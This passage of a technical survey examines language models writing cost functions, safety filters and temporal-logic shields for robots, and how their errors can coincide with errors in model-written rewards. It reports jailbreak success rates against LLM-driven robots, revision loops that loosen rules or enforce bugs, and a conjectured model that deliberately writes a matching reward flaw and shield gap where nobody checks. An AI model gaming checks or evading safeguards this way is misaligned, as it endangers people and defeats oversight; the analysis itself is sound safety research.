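Early work on the second row used language models to replace the cost function. To write a cost function by hand, someone has to know every harmful object in the agent's surroundings, as Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out. Their method predicts the cost from a sentence:

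1. GPT-3.5 condenses the constraint to its core meaning.
2. A program describes the agent's current situation in words, using fixed templates.
3. A smaller language model converts both texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings.
4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

A Lagrangian method then trains the policy on the predicted costs. In a grid world with lava, water and grass, the predictor detected 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. On some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke the rule less often than agents trained on the true cost. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms about risky but permitted moves made the agents more cautious.

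As with the cost models in Safe RLHF, the budget limits only the violations that the predictor detects. Suppose the cart has a budget of 0.6 predicted violations an hour. If the predictor misses 2% of violations at random, the true rate can be at most about 0.61. If it misses every violation that involves a kneeling worker, the budget doesn't limit those violations, yet the predictor's overall figure could still be 98%. The threshold is also hard to inspect because its values, 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in a robot task, don't correspond to a distance or a speed.

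Some rules, such as "Don't touch lava more than three times", depend on what happened earlier. In 2024, Dong, Zhu and colleagues, in *From Text to Trajectory*, trained a system on recorded behaviour paired with sentences describing the rules it broke. The system predicts whether a run has broken a rule and assigns smaller costs to earlier steps that made the violation more likely. The tests used over 200 constraints. Agents trained on the predicted costs had violation rates up to four times lower than agents trained on hand-written costs, though the rates did not reach zero.

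The hand-written cost gave agents no signal until they violated the constraint, so they had little to learn from. When the researchers removed the learned cost's smaller costs for earlier steps, the results were similar to those with the hand-written cost. The learned cost's advantage therefore isn't evidence that it defined safety better.

### Sentences enforced by a filter

A sentence can also control a filter at run time. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, have GPT-4o convert each instruction into a short template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. The cart's rule would fit this template, with "person" as the object, 2 metres as the buffer and 1 metre per second as the maximum speed. An operator can read the completed template and correct it.

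Image-recognition software then finds the object and builds a map of it from depth-camera data. A predictive filter overrides the robot's planner when the planned route leaves too little margin. The table compares this system with a filter that only prevented collisions, over 10 to 30 simulated runs for each kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Obeyed with collision filter only | Obeyed with language filter | Reached the goal safely with language filter |
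|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath an object | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near an object | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Two instructions combined | 33% | 93% | 73% |
| A vague warning, such as "Be extra careful near stairs" | 0% | 100% | 60% |

With vague warnings, the robot always obeyed them but ran out of time in 40% of runs. Sometimes the perception software marked too large an area as forbidden, and sometimes the filter kept overriding the planner even though a safe route existed.

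In 60 translation attempts, GPT-4o produced a correct template 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other 8 times, so it never produced a wrong rule. But the attempts covered only 12 instructions, five times each, which is too few to show how rare such mistakes are.

The enforcement is weaker than that of a shield built from an exact model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't formally guarantee continued safety, because it tries a limited number of random movements and checks only a short way ahead. They also assume that the surroundings don't move, but the cart's rule is about moving people.

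*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network to process a constraint written as a sentence, without a template, together with camera images. A learned safety critic then uses the result to judge each action of a robot arm. People still defined what counted as a failure during training. For "avoid the wine bottle", the arm failed if it came closer to the bottle than a set distance.

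One filter learned to enforce several such sentences, but not reliably. When the arm had to move a block, collisions with forbidden objects fell from 76% of runs to 46%, but the success rate also fell, from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to about 6%. Poor vision was only part of the problem, because the collision rates were still 46% and 48% when the researchers gave the filter the exact positions of all objects.

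The filter responded to the wording. When the researchers steered the arm towards an object in the block-moving task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in training, contact with the forbidden one rose to 52%. In another test, the sentence told the robot to grasp a cube of a certain colour, but the object of that colour was a cylinder. The robot still grasped the objects in the right order in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues point out that whether the robot should have refused depends on what the user wanted. A warehouse operator might want the cart to stop if its rule mentioned a "loading marshal" and the cart couldn't identify one.

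The researchers also tested whether vision-language models could judge from images if a rule had been broken. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate of eleven models overall, recognised 95.2% of safe situations but only 56.4% of failures. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8% of failures. Both models missed too many failures to replace a written definition, so the researchers kept their own.

### PROCO and deliberately strict cost code

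PROCO gives the language model more freedom by letting it choose how much stricter than the stated rule to make its code. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method for training policies from recorded data that contain few or no violations. Such data don't show when the cart is already too close to a person to slow down in time. For example, if a human operator always hit the emergency stop at that point, the records would contain the approach but never the violation.

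The language model writes the cost function in these steps:

1. It receives a description of the task, the safety constraint in words, and an instruction to make the code stricter than the constraint.
2. The system runs the code on up to 100 known unsafe examples. The code must flag all of them.
3. The system runs the code on the safe recordings. The share it flags must fall within a range that people have chosen.
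4. If the code fails either test, the model receives feedback and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system uses the best candidate so far.

PROCO also learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It uses this model to simulate short continuations of the recorded behaviour, and labels the dangerous ones with the cost code. Strict code helps because the simulation reaches a flagged state sooner, before its errors build up. If the code flags speeding within 3 metres instead of 2, it takes fewer simulated steps to flag a cart that is about to break the rule.

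Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, using recordings with all violations removed. They added it to three existing methods:

| Method | Tasks with a safe policy, alone | Tasks with a safe policy, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

A policy counted as safe if its normalised cost was at most 1, so a "safe" policy could still violate the constraints. Safety was much worse when the researchers left out either the instruction to be strict or the tests on data, which suggests that the model's first attempt at a faithful translation was not good enough.

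A strict margin can make up for an error in a number but not for a missing case. If the model aims for 2.5 metres and miscalculates by 0.3, the result is still stricter than 2 metres. But code that requires 2.5 metres only from people who are standing doesn't cover a worker who is kneeling. The unsafe examples may not reveal this omission either. Code that misses 1% of violations has a 37% chance of flagging all of 100 randomly chosen violations, and if none of the 100 involves a kneeling worker, the code can ignore every kneeling worker and pass.

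### RoboGuard and rules derived from a general aim

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) let a language model decide which specific rules a general aim requires. Their system, RoboGuard, supervises a robot whose plans come from another language model. In the experiments, people gave RoboGuard a description of what the robot could do and three aims: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

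While the robot is running, RoboGuard receives an updated map that lists places, objects and the connections between them. A language model considers each aim in turn, reasons step by step about how it applies to the map, and writes a temporal-logic formula. The user's messages never reach this model, so a malicious user can't talk it out of a rule. The formulas combine into one specification:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

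In the second stage, software converts φ_safe into an automaton and runs the robot's proposed plan through it, one action at a time, without using a language model. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with controls based on φ_safe.

The cart's map might list a fire exit next to the packing station. People might have forgotten to write a rule against going to the exit and waiting there, but the language model could derive one from the aim of not harming anyone. The seven harmful behaviours in the tests included blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a person and finding a weapon.

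The researchers wrote ten versions of each request and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment. They also used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. RoboPAIR is a program that writes such prompts for robots automatically. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour:

| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
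| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's rules and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. Across 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the other language model proposed. They state that safety therefore depends on how well φ_safe matches what the designer means by safety. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. In some tests, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

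Another experiment shows that an operator can learn little about actual risk from the theorem. In the office environments, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time against the normal system. Its success rate rose to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when the model's output was also made more random. The theorem holds for all three versions. GPT-4o wrote the formulas, and more recent models would probably write better ones, but the theorem would be the same.

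RoboGuard also can't replace the cart's speed shield. Its rules govern planned actions such as going to a place, and the researchers acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends critically on the physics of movement. The rules also depend on the map. In one real-world test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard made no rule about them until the robot had found someone. That works for a robot planning its next destination, but the cart needs its speed rule before it has to start braking.

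### Rules that the model proposes itself

A language model can also work with even less human direction, reviewing past behaviour and proposing rules that no person specified. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one language model, the planner, chooses actions, and another reviews completed runs and writes rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, don't take that action next". In the game Minecraft, for example, it can forbid making a second wooden pickaxe. On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard increased the completion rate by 25% compared with the planner alone.

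The generated rules are mainly about efficiency, while experts write the rules that forbid unsafe states. This division is sensible because the reviewer can only write a rule about a condition that has occurred in a past run, so it can't anticipate a new kind of accident. The system also deletes a rule once the planner has tried to break it too many times. Frequent attempts to break a rule about pickaxes suggest that it is blocking something useful, but the planner may keep trying to break the cart's speed rule only because the aisle is busy.

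Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning the rules from examples. People sort demonstrations into good and bad. A bad one might be a reply that reveals private information, or a move in a text game that kills the player. The method learns a reward and a set of cost functions together from these examples, then trains the agent to keep its expected costs within limits. In a small text-based navigation test, agents broke fewer rules after the danger zones moved, and one version broke none.

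This is early evidence from one simple environment. People specify nothing beyond the labels, and a label marks a demonstration as bad without identifying what was bad about it. Suppose every bad demonstration for the cart takes place in the dim aisle. The method could learn to avoid dim aisles, to slow down near people, or both, and any of these would fit the examples.

### What the guarantee still covers

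Let φ be the rule people intended and φ̂ the rule the language model produced. A correct shield built from φ̂ guarantees only φ̂. The guarantee extends to φ if every behaviour that satisfies φ̂ also satisfies φ, or in symbols

φ̂ ⇒ φ

The translation therefore doesn't have to be exact. "Never exceed 1 metre per second within 3 metres of a person" is a poor translation of the cart's rule, but any cart that obeys it also obeys the real one. If the distance were 1 metre instead of 3, a cart could obey the translation and still break the real rule, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

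Suppose the language model translates a rule too loosely with probability at most ε, and the shield lets the agent break the translated rule with probability at most δ. The agent then breaks the intended rule with probability at most ε + δ. Formal methods can make δ very small, but nobody has an equivalent proof for ε, which engineers can only estimate from tests.

How often the model translates also matters. PROCO's cost code is finished before training starts, so a person can read it once. RoboGuard writes new formulas as the map changes. If the map changed 500 times in a shift and each new set of formulas had an independent 0.1% chance of missing something important, the chance of at least one such omission would be 39%. In practice, the model would probably make similar choices for similar maps, so the omissions would be fewer but last longer.

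### Five translation errors

The cart's rule is one short sentence, and a model can still get it wrong in several ways:

| Error | Version produced by the model | What the cart does | Does ordinary testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | "Person" covers only people who are standing | Speeds past a kneeling worker | Only if someone kneels in a test |
| Wrong threshold | 1 metre instead of 2 | Slows down for people, but too late | Only if someone measures the distance |
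| Wrong variable | The speed requested by the policy instead of the measured speed | Obeys on level ground, but may roll too fast down a ramp | Only where the two speeds differ |
| Rule that is always true | A distance in millimetres compared with the number 2 | Never slows down for anyone | Yes, if someone watches the cart near a person; no, if they only read the violation count |
| Rule that is too strict | "Or" instead of "and" | Never exceeds 1 metre per second and refuses to come within 2 metres of anyone | Yes, almost at once |

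The wrong threshold is probably the most deceptive error, because someone watching would see the cart brake for every person it met. If the limit is set to 1 metre instead of the required 2 metres, a cart travelling at 2 metres per second starts to brake 2.5 metres from a person and is still moving at about 1.7 metres per second when it crosses the 2-metre line.

The last error can come from a single word. The correct safety margin for the cart is

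max(distance − 2, 1 − speed)

which is negative only if the cart is both too close and too fast. If the model writes "min" instead of "max", the margin is negative when either is true. Near a busy packing station, where someone is nearly always within 2 metres, the cart would freeze.

Omissions and wrong numbers can also make a rule too strict. If the model leaves out "within 2 metres of a person", the cart won't exceed 1 metre per second anywhere, and warehouse staff will quickly notice the drop in deliveries. They are less likely to notice a rule that is too loose, because it doesn't reduce deliveries and may even increase them.

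This affects any process in which engineers keep requesting new translations until the cart works well. Suppose that 10 of 100 translations are too strict and 10 are too loose. If engineers reject those that slow the cart down, they remove the strict ones and keep the loose ones, so every remaining error could injure someone. PROCO's tests are better designed because people set both a minimum and a maximum for the share of safe data that the code flags. If the minimum is above zero, code that never flags anything fails, though code that ignores kneeling workers could still pass.

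### The case for generated constraints

The alternative to a language model's constraint can be a flawed hand-written rule or no rule at all. The people who wrote the cart's speed rule understood it exactly and still forgot the fire exit. Hand-written rules also don't change when the surroundings do. Feng and colleagues give the example of a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. The hospital's engineers couldn't have known which bed, and the nurse can't write temporal logic, so without translation the robot would have no such rule. In PROCO's tests, the existing methods had almost no information about danger, and using a cost function written by a language model was much safer than using none.

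People can get much of this benefit without giving up their own guarantee. They write the rules they are sure of as formulas, the language model may only add to them, and the shield enforces both:

φ_human ∧ φ̂

Any behaviour that satisfies the combination also satisfies φ_human, so even a useless generated rule can't weaken a human one. Feng and colleagues similarly add spoken instructions to a basic rule against collisions that always applies. For the cart, people would keep control of the speed rule, and the model could add a rule about the exit. If the model failed to identify the exit, the speed rule would still apply in full.

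The added rules can still forbid too much. If the human and generated rules together leave no permitted action, the shield needs a way to choose which rules to drop. LogicGuard then returns to a minimum set of hand-written rules, and the cart should do the same. A generated rule can also make the cart stop where it shouldn't. For example, a rule to halt whenever someone is within 2 metres might stop it directly in front of the fire exit, which no human rule forbids.

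## Shared errors when one model writes both reward and constraints

If a language model writes both the reward and the constraint set, the same mistake can end up in both. Training then favours a dangerous behaviour and the shield allows it, which is a common-mode failure.

### The cost of a matching error

Take any one hazard, such as speeding past a kneeling worker. Call the reward wrong about the hazard if the highest-scoring behaviour includes it, and call the constraint wrong if the shield permits it. The probability that both are wrong is

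P(both wrong) = P(reward wrong) × P(constraint wrong, if the reward is wrong)

Suppose the reward and the constraint are each wrong about 10% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of hazards. If half of the reward errors come with a matching constraint error, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Out of 1,000 hazards, the cart would have no protection from 50 instead of 10. Testing the reward and the constraint separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still have an error rate of 10%.

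The gap grows as the programs improve. If each is wrong about 1% of hazards, independence gives a joint rate of 0.01%, while matching errors in half the cases give 0.5%. An engineer who simply multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. (Even the independent 1% is not harmless, since training can lead a policy into any gap that earns it more reward.)

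Suppose the cart's wheels let it slide sideways, and its speed sensor measures only forward motion. When the cart moves forwards at 0.9 metres per second and sideways at 1.2, its true speed is √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5 metres per second, but the sensor reads 0.9, which is within the limit.

If the language model uses this sensor for both the speed penalty and the shield, the cart can slide past people on the fast route without losing points or triggering the brakes. A violation count based on the same sensor would stay at zero. If only the reward used the sensor, the shield would still brake the cart, and if only the shield used it, the original 20-point penalty would still make the slow route score higher.

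### Four routes to a shared error

| Route | How it could produce the sideways-motion error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same misreading of the task | The model takes "speed" to mean forward speed whenever it reads the rule | Indirect, from studies of programs and exam questions |
| The same faulty source | The simulator's code has a variable called "speed" that holds only forward speed, and both programs use it | Indirect, from studies of software tests |
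| One revision loop | The model switches the shield to forward speed because deliveries then go up | Conjecture, with a partial parallel in software testing |
| Deliberate coordination | The model writes a reward that favours sliding and a shield that permits it, on purpose | Conjecture |

Most of the indirect evidence comes from programs that do the same job. A reward and a shield do different jobs, so their errors may overlap less. But they often have to define the same things, such as speed, distance and what counts as a person, and a mistake in a shared definition affects both.

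### E2CFD, where the model also writes the score

An early system came close to giving one model both jobs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, used a language model to write cost functions and also the score that judged them:

1. The model reads descriptions of the task and the safety requirement, along with the original reward and cost code, and writes several cost functions. People add some imperfect ones of their own.
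2. Software removes code that doesn't run, and a person rejects any cost function that clearly contradicts the requirement.
3. The system trains a policy with each remaining cost function and scores the result, often after only a short period of training.
4. It combines the cost functions into a weighted sum, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. It trains a policy on the combination, keeps the combination if it is the best so far, and shows it to the model for the next round.

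The system then adds the cost to the task reward and trains with an ordinary algorithm, so the cost becomes a penalty inside the reward, with no budget or multiplier.

In the only task tested, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas at fixed positions. The robot had 22 hazard exposures per 100 episodes with a standard algorithm that had no safety measures, and between 0 and 3.9 with E2CFD, depending partly on which score was used. With one model-written score, it had no exposures when the system judged policies late in training and 2.3 when it judged them early. With another, the figures were 1.3 and 3.9. These are good results, but they come from only three random seeds.

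Reward and constraints remained partly separate. The benchmark supplied the task reward and its own count of hazard exposures, so the researchers could still detect a dangerous policy if the model's score was faulty. People also reviewed the cost code. But training used one combined signal, and nothing outside the policy could stop an unsafe action. A warehouse that copied the system would have to build its own independent count of hazard exposures.

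Without an independent check on violations, the weighting step could favor a faulty cost function. Suppose the model writes two cost functions for the cart, each charging 20 points per violation. One uses true speed and the other uses forward speed. The model's score is deliveries per hour minus 4 for each violation, and it also uses forward speed to count violations. The policy trained with the correct cost takes the slow route and scores 8. The policy trained with the faulty cost slides along the fast route and scores 12, although it breaks the real rule 3 times an hour.

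If the system scales the scores to add up to 1, the correct cost gets a weight of 0.4 and the faulty one 0.6. A sideways violation now costs 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and the hourly totals are:

fast route: 12 × 10 − 3 × 8 = 96

slow route: 8 × 10 = 80

The correct cost function alone would have kept the cart on the slow route. The faulty score diluted it until it no longer did.

Two newer systems also do not have a language model write both the task reward and separately enforced constraints. In PROCO, Xue and colleagues have the model write only the cost code. Chua and colleagues learn the reward and the constraints from the same labelled examples, so a hazard missing from those examples could be missing from both.

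### Programs that fail on the same inputs

N-version programming is an old idea for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides each output. It works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input, and engineers long assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, which consisted of a million more.

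Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, one condition required checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them to correct.

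*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers supporters of N-version programming who disputed the experiment. The original paper claimed less than some readers assumed. It covered one problem and concluded that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that voting was useless. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

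In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts to implement the same specification, of which 48 passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

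Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given circle has a radius of 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they don't.

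The problem was probably less varied than the total of 429 suggests. Within each programming language alone, two or more programs failed together on 419 tests, which suggests that one group of programs sharing one mistake caused nearly all the overlap. This is still good evidence that a mistake can recur across tools and languages, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, especially as 27 of the 48 programs never failed.

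*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that depends less on one specification. It used 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. For each pair of programs, it compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance gives an average of 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 shared failure.

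On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did. The higher rate on edge cases is a bad sign for safety rules, because accidents often involve unusual situations. Part of the overlap reflects tests that are hard for any program rather than a common approach, but a shared failure leaves the cart without a working safeguard whatever the cause.

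Different failures could also have the same cause. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. A reward and a shield could similarly share a misunderstanding without failing in exactly the same situations.

The same tendency appears across many more models on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so 33% is probably too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure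 Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models, and still found agreement above chance on average.

Engineers can't easily check whether the reward and the constraint fail independently if the system rarely fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. If the reward and the constraint were both wrong on 0.01% of hazards, engineers would need to examine about 100,000 hazards to find ten joint errors, and they would need to know the right answer for each.

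### Tests that inherit a program's faults

A software test runs a program on some input and compares the output with the correct answer. Like a constraint, it checks behaviour that something else produced. Software tests are therefore a useful guide to what may happen when a language model writes a reward and then writes the shield in the same conversation.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs for standard programming tasks and kept faulty ones. The model that wrote each faulty program then wrote tests, either in the same conversation or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description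 alone.

Giving a model the description alongside the faulty code hardly helped, which suggests that it relied mainly on the code. Prompts that told the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests did not remove the effect either. The affected tests often used inputs that made the program misbehave. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the problem was the tests' expected answers, though they did not check these directly. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a model treats a bug as intended behaviour and writes a test that requires it.

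The 25% is also low, so hiding the faulty code only partly solves the problem. The researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, which makes both figures worse than they would be for typical bugs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which also selected difficult faults in model-written code, found that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of them, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the correct behaviour.

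This is a reason to keep the reward code out of the prompt when a model writes the cart's shield. If the reward contains a line that sets speed equal to forward speed, the model may well copy it. Writing the shield in a new conversation would prevent that copying, but it wouldn't fix a fault in the simulator's own code. If the simulator stores forward speed under the name "speed", a different model in a separate conversation could make the same mistake, and so could a person.

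### A revision loop that loosens the rule

Now suppose the language model can revise both the reward and the shield after each round of training. The system accepts a revision if deliveries do not fall and the violation count does not rise. The cart starts with a correct shield and makes 8 deliveries an hour. The model then changes the shield and the violation count to use forward speed. The cart can now slide along the fast route, so it makes 12 deliveries an hour with no recorded violations, and the system accepts the change.

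The loop would also reject a later correction by the model, because restoring true speed would cut deliveries from 12 to 8. The rule for accepting revisions is enough to cause this, even if no single change is malicious or especially careless.

The nearest evidence comes from *regression tests*, which check that later changes to a program haven't altered its behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put faults into 145 past changes to three large software projects. A language model wrote a test for each faulty version and revised it up to six times until the faulty code passed. Such systems normally discard any test that the current code fails, so they discard the tests that would reveal a fault.

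Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and the researchers could count those only because they kept tests that a normal system would have thrown away. After several later changes to the software, 83% to 91% of the tests that had enforced the fault still did.

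This shows that a loop can select checks that protect a mistake. These tests had no task score, so they don't show that a model would loosen a safety rule to improve one. E2CFD has some of the parts needed for that to happen, since it changes the weights of its cost functions according to a score that a model wrote, but its hazard exposures fell. Researchers could test the conjecture by giving a model write access to a reward and a shield and comparing every accepted revision with a violation count that the model can't edit.

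### Deliberate coordination

A model could in principle write a faulty reward and a matching gap in the shield on purpose. Its goal would have to be the dangerous behaviour or something that behaviour makes possible, and it would have to remember or recognise its earlier work. The experiments on programs, exam questions and tests measured ordinary mistakes and did not check for intent, so they provide no evidence either way.

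If it did happen, the earlier calculation would understate the danger. A model that matched every reward error with a constraint error would raise the joint error rate from 5% to 10%, which is the reward's own error rate. Random tests would also be unreliable, because the model could place the gap in cases it predicted nobody would check.

### How much a different model, language or prompt helps

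Engineers could try to separate the errors by using a different model for the constraints, a different programming language or a differently worded prompt. Nogueira and colleagues measured how much each choice helps when three programs vote. They divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have produced, so 1 means the full benefit and 0 means none:

| What the three programs share or vary | All the same | At least two different |
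|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Even with different models, voting gave less than half the benefit it would have given if their errors had been independent. The prompts in this study all described the same task but asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or an unusual solution. Removing faulty code from a prompt is a different kind of change, and the work on software tests suggests it matters more.

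The results also depended on which models were paired. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. The study did not include the largest systems, so newer models may behave differently.

Using different coding tools or programming languages also brought limited gains in the repeated missile experiment. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same coding tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) among pairs from different tools. The share was also 55% for pairs in different programming languages (81 of 146). Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for one program to 131 for three. But a reward and a shield can't vote this way, because they don't produce answers to the same question.

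Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but also found a pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared a larger proportion of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but engineers can't assume that the remaining ones will be independent.

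Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to choose models. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when combined. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. Agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the most different. Grouping pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning made almost no difference on its own, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

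As a rough illustration, suppose that a well-chosen second model halved the excess in the cart's joint error rate. The excess is 4 percentage points, because the rate is 5% and would be 1% if the errors were independent. Halving it would leave both programs wrong on the same 3% of hazards, which is a useful improvement but still three times the rate an engineer would calculate by assuming independence.

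The second model might also be less accurate. In the original example, the joint rate was 5% because half of the reward errors had a matching constraint error. If a weaker model's constraints were wrong about 20% of hazards but shared only 30% of the reward errors, the joint rate would fall to 3%. But the shield would have twice as many gaps, and the cart could hurt people whenever it entered one by accident. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar limit to the benefit of using different models. Their most reliable pair was right 97% of the time, while the better model in that pair was right 98% of the time on its own.

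Using a human author also adds variety, and the proposed arrangement relies on this. None of these studies measured how often people and language models make the same mistakes, but the two missile experiments suggest that they sometimes do. In 1986, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited precision. In 2026, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the angle on the other side of the same corner and failed in borderline cases for the same reason.

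## Ways to check a machine-written constraint set

Since different authors can make the same mistake, a warehouse also needs ways to find errors in a rule after a language model has written it. Each check catches only some kinds of error:

| Check | What it should catch or prevent | Error in the cart's rules that it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the rule | Any error the reader notices | A plausible condition that is slightly wrong |
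| A person judges behaviours on which two versions disagree | The wrong version | A condition that neither version mentions, such as kneeling |
| Software checks the logic | Rules that nothing can break, that nothing can satisfy, or that contradict each other | 1 metre instead of 2 |
| Engineers plant errors on purpose | Weaknesses in the other checks | A kind of error that nobody thought to plant |
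| The model writes the rule without seeing the reward | Errors copied from the reward | A requirement that people forgot, such as keeping the fire exit clear |

Most of the evidence comes from software testing, where an *assertion* is a line of code stating what must be true of a program's output. A constraint does a similar job for the cart's behaviour, so findings about how people read and models write short logical statements probably carry over. The exact success rates may not, because the tested programs were mostly short and didn't have to handle brakes, cameras or people.

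### Reading the rules

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. The programmers read short functions, each with a description of its purpose and a model-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They identified 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and more experienced programmers did no better.

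Suppose a language model writes 100 rules and 10 are wrong. A reader with these success rates would accept about 5 of the wrong rules and 67 of the correct ones, so 7% of the accepted rules would still be wrong. The reader would also reject 23 correct rules.

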